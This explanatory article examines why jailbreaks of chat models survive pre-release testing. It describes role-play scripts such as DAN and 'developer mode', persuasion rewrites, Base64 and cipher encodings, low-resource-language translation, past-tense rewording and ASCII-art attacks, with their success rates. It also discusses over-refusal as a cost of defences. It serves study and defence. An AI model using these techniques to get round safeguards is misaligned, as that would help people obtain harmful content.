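# Why jailbreaks of safety-tuned chat models get past pre-release testing

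## What a jailbreak is and how chat models are tested before release

A jailbreak is a user input that makes an AI chat model give help its developer meant it to withhold. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers, and add further safeguards around the models. Before a release, the developer and often outside specialists test these defenses by attacking the model. Users still find jailbreaks after release. Following a dispute over a jailbreak found within days of a model's launch, Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust against jailbreaks.

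As a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a publisher runs a chat model for discussing detective novels and trains it never to reveal an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the model declines. The reader then asks for a letter in which the retired detective reminisces about the case to an old friend, and the model writes it and names the murderer. This requires no software fault. The model still contains the name, and its training taught it to decline direct requests for it but not requests like this one.

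Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, also includes a user's own attempts to override the developer's instructions, which it calls "direct" injection. Those attempts overlap with jailbreaks. The third-party attack is a separate problem because the attacker can usually only plant text in what the model reads, not persuade it through conversation.

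Unlike a jailbreak, which changes only what the user types, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new examples. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs are sometimes enough to undo a model's refusals. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can fine-tune it without the developer's permission. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Xander Davies reported much less progress in protecting models with downloadable weights, because attackers can remove the safeguards.

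### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model learns to refuse requests late in its training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up subjects such as chemistry and programming but no habit of refusing. Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. Some of the responses are refusals, such as politely declining to help someone build a bomb.

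Developers then train the model on preferences. People compare two responses to the same message and choose one. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices as a score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model so that its responses score higher. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also use feedback that AI systems generate from a set of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which scales better than paying people. "Safety training" refers to any part of these training stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

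A model could pass a test of harmlessness alone by refusing every request. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's early models, which were trained using a preference model that accounted for both. The model therefore learns a compromise between answering and refusing from examples, and it can misjudge a request unlike them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities intact, so a model that refuses a direct request may comply when somebody rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context.

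### One request, several layers

Because models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, developers add other layers of protection. The term "safeguards" covers all of these layers, including the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one set of safeguards. For example, a user might ask GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, for a better way to grow a toxin.

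A classifier first checks the request. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller, models or detectors that flag or block harmful inputs or outputs. This one is fast and crude, and determines only whether the conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas in which OpenAI considers the model capable enough to need extra protection. Toxins fall under biology and chemistry, so the conversation also goes to a slower monitor, a language model that places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

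If its safety training works, the chat model refuses a harmful request by itself. If it starts to answer, an activation classifier checks the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text, for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If the classifier finds one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then blocks or resumes the response.

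Account review works on a longer timescale. A user who keeps asking about toxins may eventually trigger automated review, and sometimes human review. The user may then lose access to some of the model's capabilities or to the whole account. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to use a more cautious setting for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A history of suspicious requests can therefore make the next attempt harder.

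Anthropic built similar layers for Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers deliberately block many cybersecurity requests that are probably innocent and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes as having real drawbacks with customers. Because of the safety margin, a user can get past the classifier and still get nothing dangerous. People disagree about whether that counts as a jailbreak.

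A test may cover only some of these layers. OpenAI's standard jailbreak evaluations for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra attack the model directly, without the production classifiers around it. This is reasonable, since a weakness in one layer is easier to find and fix when no other layer hides it. But the score doesn't measure the safety of the whole product. A monitor may catch a harmful answer that the model produces, and layers that each work alone may leave gaps between them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found such gaps in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's products from end to end. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that configuration mistakes had left routes by which malicious content could enter or leave without triggering moderation at all.

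In the same tests, OpenAI switched off its account bans so that the testers could keep going. By the end, the testers were setting off many moderation flags before they found an attack that beat every other safeguard. UK AISI thought these flags would probably have got a real attacker banned, so the tests made attacks look easier than they were.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a fixed suite of attack prompts, written in advance and run unchanged against each model. A grader (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response counts as harmful help. A suite is easy to rerun and allows comparison between models, but it becomes outdated as new attacks appear. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled prompts that attacker models had devised to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse on these prompts, as expected, and Astra's high refusal rate shows mainly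 that it withstands attacks aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of Astra's training data. This guards against Astra passing by memorizing the attacks, but it doesn't test Astra against attacks that nobody has devised yet.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. In AI, according to *STAR* (2024), the term now covers any method that probes a system adversarially.

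In one of the early large exercises with human attackers, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, gave them loose instructions to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. After each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. The second response gave workers another chance to find a failure. Anthropic also trained its preference model on these comparisons, so the exercise served both testing and safety training.

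The workers attacked models of three sizes, with various protections. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but the other types showed no such trend. One type was protected only by a prompt full of examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. This protection had looked surprisingly effective in the team's earlier work, which used a fixed set of test prompts, but it made no discernible difference against live attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people are.

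Human testers also missed things. Around 80% of the attacks came from about 50 of the workers, and some workers reused a template, probably because they were paid by the task. Nobody tried to obtain harmful code, although the models had been trained on Python programs. When Anthropic's staff tested the RLHF model informally, they found that it would play a malevolent character on request and produce offensive text in that role. The released dataset contains no attacks of this type, though role-play later became one of the main families of jailbreak.

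Automated red-teaming uses a machine to generate attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind described the basic loop, in which one language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Their target was a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and it was guided by a hand-written prompt and had no safety training. Most of what they found would not count as a jailbreak today, but later testing kept the method. They generated half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

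They then used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to provoke offensive replies. Its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. An automated attacker rewarded only for success can keep exploiting one weakness and miss others. To counter this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty that kept the questions more varied but somewhat lowered the success rate. They also cautioned that a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk only for the kind of question tested. Even that conclusion is unreliable if the classifier misses harmful answers.

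Testing has since grown much larger in scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an A100, a type of AI chip.

The remaining kind of test gives outside testers access that ordinary users don't have. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain guardrails. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor that was judging their attacks. Four private red-teaming organisations had more than a month with GPT-5.6 and saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Developers grant this access because they want a conservative estimate of safety, just as companies that hire people to break into their networks often let them start partway inside. A jailbreak found this way might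 take an ordinary user much longer to find. If these testers find nothing, that is better evidence of safety than if people with ordinary accounts find nothing.

### What the results count

Testers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of requests for which it obtains harmful help. Readers can't interpret the rate without knowing which share it is. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and get 50 successes, each on a different request. The attack worked on 5% of attempts and 50% of requests. OpenAI's multi-turn test for GPT-6 Astra is closer to the stricter, per-request measure, since the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts allowed.

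The rate also depends on the grader. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations from Anthropic's exercise, their ratings and the attacker's agreed poorly. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some attackers had asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and it was unclear whether they knew enough to judge the answers.

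Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, while a narrow one unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information, and contrasts it with getting a model to say something toxic once. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each would make the attack impractical.

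Anthropic also defines a less serious category, the minor jailbreak, which reaches only the safety margin or sometimes ambiguous territory. It classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. The company has an interest in this classification, and others have used the word "jailbreak" more loosely. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and a developer who replied that it was not a real one. To help settle such disputes, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale is based on how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain.

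Finally, attackers differ in what they can see. With black-box access, they see only outputs, like an ordinary user. Grey-box access adds some of the defence's internals, such as the monitor reasoning and classifier labels that UK AISI received for GPT-5.6. White-box access means having the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The loop that Perez and colleagues devised needs only black-box access, so attackers can run it too.

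## Role-play, personas and persuasion

The oldest type of jailbreak requires only black-box access and ordinary language. The user puts a prohibited request inside a story, gives the model a character to play, claims a job that would justify the question, or makes an emotional appeal. The retired detective's letter in the earlier example is a jailbreak of this type. Honest users do all of these things too, so these jailbreaks are hard to test for, and training a model to resist them can make it refuse honest users.

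### Competing objectives

The usual explanation for these attacks, competing objectives, comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Training pushes a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals agree on most inputs, but an attacker looks for an input on which they conflict, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring an instruction or by writing text very unlike its training data.

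The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt is a well-known example from early 2023. Its long instructions tell the model to play a character called DAN, who has no rules, and to begin its replies with DAN's name. Instruction tuning trains the model to follow such instructions. The model writes its reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far, so after an opening in DAN's voice the most likely continuation is what DAN would say. Safety training still pushes towards a refusal, but refusing would be inconsistent with the character.

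Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve this, because they trace the problem to what training rewards. Their example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, whose reinforcement learning combined the preference score with a penalty for drifting from the original model and a term for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Even safety training therefore traded refusals off against other objectives. Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside the closed models they attacked, so their evidence is indirect. Attacks that exploited this conflict between objectives often worked, and versions with the conflict removed mostly failed.

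When a harmful request is framed as fiction, the task of writing a convincing scene competes with refusing. Accurate details make a scene about a drug dealer, for example, more convincing. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), a study of automatically generated stories like these, describes a model that played a screenwriter and produced a real step-by-step guide. The attacks succeeded on every misinformation request to GPT-4 but only a third of those to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes the gap to GPT-4's stronger creative training, but this is a guess because the two models differ in many other ways.

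A user who claims a profession changes the apparent purpose of a request without changing the task. An explanation of how phishing emails fool people is useful to both a security trainer and a thief, and the model usually can't check which one is asking. Phrases such as "for research" strengthen the case for helping, so *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes them under competing objectives.

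Emotional appeals are the odder case, since nobody deliberately trained models to give in to them. The best known, the "grandma exploit" that a Reddit user shared in 2023, obtained a bomb recipe. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, suggests that models learn patterns of social influence from the human dialogue in their training data. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, add that human raters reward polite and cooperative responses, which may also teach a model to give in to social pressure. They call this the most plausible account but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

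### The prompts people shared

Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared over the following year, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had given them, and checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days.

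Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts by counting how many single-character edits would turn one into another. This gave 131 groups, most of them tiny. The original DAN prompt and its close copies formed the earliest of the large groups. In other groups, the prompt writers claimed that the model was in a special developer mode, built a fictional world around the request, or had the model play two characters who contradicted each other.

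They then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and tried them on 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, asking each question five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts obtained answers 69% of the time on average, and the best one almost always did. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of those had been online for over 240 days.

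The average is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 already answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. Many of those were requests for legal opinions or political lobbying. The effect is much clearer for illegal activity, where direct questions succeeded 5% of the time, the average jailbreak 52% and the best jailbreak every time. The jailbreaks slightly lowered the success rate for lobbying, and in one case a model playing a character devoted to "satisfying men's desires" declined to write campaign emails.

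A jailbreak prompt's popularity was a poor guide to its strength. Shen and colleagues also tried 129 prompts from the smaller groups, and these had an average success rate of 64%, nearly as high as that of the famous ones. Sixteen of them exceeded 95%, and a tester who had collected only the best-known prompts would have missed them all.

### Persuasion without a script

DAN and similar prompts are long, recognisable scripts. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether everyday persuasion would work without such a script. They drew 40 techniques from psychology, marketing and other social sciences, including logical appeals, endorsements by authorities, compliments and threats. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite blunt harmful requests using a specified technique.

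Researchers first tried 33,600 persuasive rewrites of 42 harmful requests on the ordinary GPT-3.5. The model refused the requests when they were stated plainly, but persuasion succeeded in all 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and authority endorsements worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did poorly. The best technique depended on the request. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, so developers can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

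In a harder test, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriter on prompts that had already succeeded and gave it 50 new requests. It tried all 40 techniques on each request, starting a new conversation each time, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. Llama 2 and GPT-4 each gave harmful help on 92% of the requests, and GPT-3.5 did so on 94%. Since the attacker could send up to 400 prompts per request, the chance of success for any single prompt may have been far lower.

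The persuasion attack succeeded sooner against GPT-4 than against the weaker GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues think a more capable model may respond more to persuasion because it understands it better. But the attack failed against Claude 1 and Claude 2 in a shorter test of three cycles, so capability alone can't explain the results. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may have helped the Claude models resist.

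### After developers trained against the scripts

Developers targeted the known scripts, with some success. When Shen and colleagues repeated their tests on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, average success had fallen from 69% to 10%. But this version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question was placed inside one of the old scripts, so OpenAI's safeguard was apparently detecting the scripts rather than harmful requests. Small rewordings undid much of the improvement, raising the best success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

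In tests by Wei and colleagues, role-play scripts never worked on Claude v1.3, but other kinds of attack did. The model also refused a harmless request when it was placed inside those scripts.

By 2026, fixed scripts had almost stopped working on leading models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play, to make about 47,000 attempts on each of two Anthropic models. Only 0.17% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful.

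Persuasion has remained more effective. Franco used the method of Zeng and colleagues to make one attempt at each of 7,826 harmful requests. It succeeded on 3.00% of them with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with the newer Fable 5.1. The attacker model changed between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tests, so the increase may not be due to Fable 5.1 alone. Persuasion worked far more often on requests to Fable 5.1 for help with psychological manipulation, succeeding on 45.6% of them. These figures are not comparable with the 92% from 2024, because that test allowed hundreds of attempts per request.

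A model can also provide much of the harmful information requested without complying fully. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, rewrote about 80 harmful requests as academic research, crime prevention, forensic training or fiction, and sent the rewritten requests to three models from 2025. They graded each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for full help. Their leakage score is the average grade as a percentage of the maximum, so a response containing most of the requested information counts as two thirds of a success.

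| Model | Full help, direct request | Full help, framed request | Leakage score, direct request | Leakage score, framed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 7% | 7% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 33% | 21% | 72% |

Framing barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave full help, which is the usual measure, but the leakage score showed a serious weakness in all three models. The leakage score probably overstates the danger. In one case, a request for a fake news article was reframed as forensic training, and the response was a guide to investigating disinformation campaigns. The judge, another instance of Claude Sonnet 4, marked this as a partial leak, though a real investigator would have wanted that answer. But the rate of full help is too lenient, because an attacker may be able to fill in a few missing details.

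Meincke and colleagues isolated the effect of persuasion more cleanly. They wrote pairs of prompts similar in length, tone and context, but only one prompt in each pair used a principle of persuasion, such as authority or reciprocity. The prompts asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, for help making regulated drugs. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% of the time with it.

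Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so 51.3% isn't an estimate of compliance with the requests that developers guard most closely. The 16-point difference is better evidence. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. Reasoning evidently didn't make the models immune to persuasion, though an earlier study by the same team found a larger effect, roughly 40 points, on the older GPT-4o mini.

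Quite plain framing sometimes works on larger models too. In *ADVERSA* (2026), presenting a request as graduate-level research jailbroke both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first round. *ADVERSA* ran only five conversations per model, too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

### Why testers can't list the frames

A test suite can include every technique in the taxonomy of Zeng and colleagues and still cover very little, because each technique can be worded in any number of ways. Meincke and colleagues found that the size of an effect varied substantially with how they worded a principle, and they warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles. If a model resists the only appeal to authority in a suite, the tester has learned little about how it would respond to other appeals to authority.

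People also keep inventing new frames. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) embedded harmful material in the plots of 40 cyberpunk stories and asked models to analyse them using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme for folk tales. The request looks like homework for a literature course, and someone writing a test suite would be unlikely to think of including it.

Models also have different weaknesses. In Franco's tests, which included automated search as well as persuasion, Opus 4.8 was most vulnerable to technical requests such as exploit development, which both Fable models handled well. Fable 5.1 was weaker on manipulation and white-collar crime. Testers who reuse prompts that worked against one model may therefore miss the weaknesses of its successor.

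Automated attacks are not a reliable substitute for human testers. Li, Han and colleagues found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced human testers had success rates about 20 to 65 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined on three hardened models from 2024, although the humans had the advantage of several turns of conversation.

Filtering out the whole family isn't a good option either, because much of it is legitimate. When Shen and colleagues mapped their collection by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, stories and characters. Novelists, teachers and security staff send requests like these every day, and often the only difference is what the person intends to do with the answer.

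### The cost of refusing more

A developer can train a model to refuse more of these requests, but it will then also refuse some honest people. Researchers call this over-refusal and can measure it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

Ordinary tests of usefulness can miss a rise in refusals caused by a defence. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model with either of two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but the defences raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

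*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares four methods of hardening Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model. Across six attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.2% to between 1.3% and 8.8%, depending on the method. All four methods also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, with the share of XSTest prompts it answered falling from 72% to between 10% and 60%. The method that preserved the most helpfulness was also among the safest, with attacks succeeding 1.9% of the time, so better training can soften the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

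Besides causing over-refusal, defences against persuasion can make a model less helpful. The strongest defence that Zeng and colleagues tried used a second model to strip each message down to its core request before the chat model saw it. This cut the success rate of persuasion on GPT-4 from 92% to 2%, but it also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10. Instructing the model to resist persuasion barely reduced helpfulness, but the attack still succeeded on 38% of requests.

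The acceptable level of over-refusal depends on how many users are honest and how much harm the others could do. Suppose 10,000 people each send a request framed as fiction or research, and ten of them mean harm. A new defence cuts the attackers' success rate from 50% to 10% but refuses an extra 16% of the honest requests. It stops four attackers and turns away about 1,600 honest users. That may be a good trade-off for requests about dangerous pathogens, but it would be a terrible one for crime fiction. Anthropic accepts a trade-off of this kind with Fable 5's safety margin in cybersecurity.

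## Encodings, ciphers and low-resource languages

Some jailbreaks keep the meaning of a request and change only how it is written. Suppose the reader from the earlier example asks in Morse code for the murderer's name. The model learned Morse code in pretraining, but its safety training probably consisted of questions in ordinary prose, so it may decode and answer a question that it refuses in plain English.

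Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. A model can therefore follow instructions in many forms in which it never learned to refuse, including rare languages, ciphers, odd spellings and unusual output formats. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) report in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that most training and testing still happens in English.

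### Old requests in new forms

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. One method was a control that sent the request unchanged. The others included simple disguises, popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, disguises that a language model helped to write, and combinations of these.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" first tested jailbreaks on 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the rest were adapted from attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. These were deliberately hard targets, since the developers had used similar examples to guide safety training. The researchers labelled the responses by hand and counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

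The main encoding was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The table shows the success rates of some of the attacks on the 32 requests.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 alone | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 plus instructions that discourage refusal | 56% | 66% |
| The same, plus constraints on style, content and format | 94% | 81% |
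| At least one of the attacks tried | 100% | 100% |

The last row matters most for testing. The developers had red-teamed their models on requests like these and trained them to refuse. The models refused nearly all of the requests when asked directly, but every request worked in at least one other form.

To check that they hadn't just tuned their attacks to 32 requests, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 generate a larger set and kept the 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused. They didn't look at these requests until they had collected the results. The best single attack succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. At least one of the top three attacks succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

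The strongest attacks exploited both weaknesses at once, so their success doesn't measure mismatched generalisation alone. Base64 by itself is clearer evidence of it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* suggests that combinations might do so well because each added disguise takes the prompt further from anything in the safety training, so a model that resists two techniques separately may still fail when they are combined.

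### Translation

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Direct requests in English succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 53% for requests in Zulu. An attacker who could try each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded on 79% of them. For four high-resource languages, including Arabic and Hindi, the figure was 11%.

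The attack works only in a language that the model handles fairly well but that safety training has covered little. Attacks in Hmong and Guarani succeeded less often than attacks in Zulu because about two thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were nonsense or merely translated the question.

Yong and colleagues also retried Base64, and it worked on one of the 520 requests. They suspected that OpenAI had added protection against it. If so, OpenAI had blocked an encoding that researchers had publicised, while anyone could still bypass its safeguards with a free translation tool.

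Translation alone has since become much less effective. In 2023, another team found that GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in Swahili. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 47 requests from the same dataset, translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17% in Zulu (about eight of the 47 requests) and 13% in Swahili.

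Conversations of several turns still worked in all four languages, but they also worked in English, so the language can't be the main reason. Using native speakers instead of machine translation raised the success rate from 69% to 89% in Afrikaans and from 49% to 62% in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translation. But human testers also raised the rate in English, which needed no translation, from 73% to 88%. Much of the gain probably came from the humans' ability to adapt to the model's replies, which the automated test couldn't do.

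The models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Xhosa and Zulu, and a test that counts only harmful answers will record those replies as safe. A low count of harmful answers may therefore just mean that the tester translated the requests badly.

### The past tense

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With up to 20 rewordings of each request, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, it reached 57% after one attempt.

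These figures depend on the grader. The figure was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with Llama-3 70B. Rewording requests in the future tense succeeded on 61% of them with GPT-4o, so the past tense isn't the whole explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about future actions.

Researchers could fix the past-tense weakness once they knew about it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2%, attacks succeeded on 24% of requests and the model refused only 6% of the harmless ones.

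A developer can patch a known form with fairly little effort, though the model will then refuse some more harmless requests. It is much harder to know which forms need patching. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages but failed to carry over to requests in the past tense, which few people would have guessed.

### Does a more capable model help the attacker or the defender?

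Attackers can disguise requests in more ways when a model can read more codes, but the model may also be better at recognising what a disguised request is for, and there is evidence for both effects.

In early results, these attacks worked better on the more capable model. The Base64 attack worked on a third of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't follow the encoding. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with a method called CipherChat. It tested both models in enciphered conversations, using 199 requests from each of 11 areas of harm, in English and Chinese. The best English cipher drew unsafe replies 23.7% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 72.1% of the time from GPT-4. In the sample of Morse code replies that people checked, none of GPT-3.5's were sensible, compared with 86% of GPT-4's.

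But the ciphers may not account for all of CipherChat's success, because it also gave the model a role as a cipher expert and showed it examples of unsafe answers. Yuan and colleagues tested the same role and examples in plain language. On English questions about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time, compared with 55% to 73% with the real ciphers. With the examples but not the role, the rate was only 1%. GPT-4's greater tendency to follow the role and examples may therefore have mattered as much as its ability to decode.

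A model can also be vulnerable to requests written in a form it reads badly. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the incriminating words in 50 requests with pictures of those words made from keyboard characters. The attack drew extremely harmful answers 52% of the time on average across five models, compared with 1% for direct requests. Yet GPT-4, the best reader of the five, identified only a quarter of single characters drawn this way. The models were apparently guessing the missing word from the rest of the sentence.

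This suggests that a model might be easier to defend if it could read the pictures better, and Jiang and colleagues ran a small test of this. They trained GPT-3.5 to read the pictures, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 72%. The share of extremely harmful answers fell from 72% to 64%, but this is weak evidence because the drop is only about four requests out of 50.

Tests on newer models provide better evidence that obvious disguises can backfire. When Dhahbi and Thimmaraju swapped letters for lookalike symbols or split a request into pieces, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all leaked slightly less than when asked directly. Gemini's leakage score was 21% for direct requests and about 15% for disguised ones. Claude sometimes pointed out that the user was breaking up the request to get an answer, then refused. Honest users rarely have a reason to write like that, so the disguise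 is itself a sign of an attack.

Unusual output formats had the opposite effect. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju combined the research and fiction framings described earlier with requests for answers in formats such as pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. GPT-5 gave full help 61% of the time, up from 7% with framing alone. Claude's rate rose from 3% to 24%, and Gemini's barely changed. These prompts also asked the models to avoid harmful-sounding words, so the format may not explain the whole increase. Still, developers often ask for pseudocode, and a request for it doesn't look suspicious the way scrambled spelling does.

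Obvious disguises don't always backfire, however. *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack that chooses among 21 ciphers. Within ten attempts, it succeeded against leading models on more than 60% of the requests in the hardest sets tested. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju applied each disguise only once per request, which may explain part of the difference.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have more opportunity to notice that a decoded request is harmful. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that attacks seeking malware or illicit instructions succeeded 65.5% of the time on reasoning models and 84.4% on other models.

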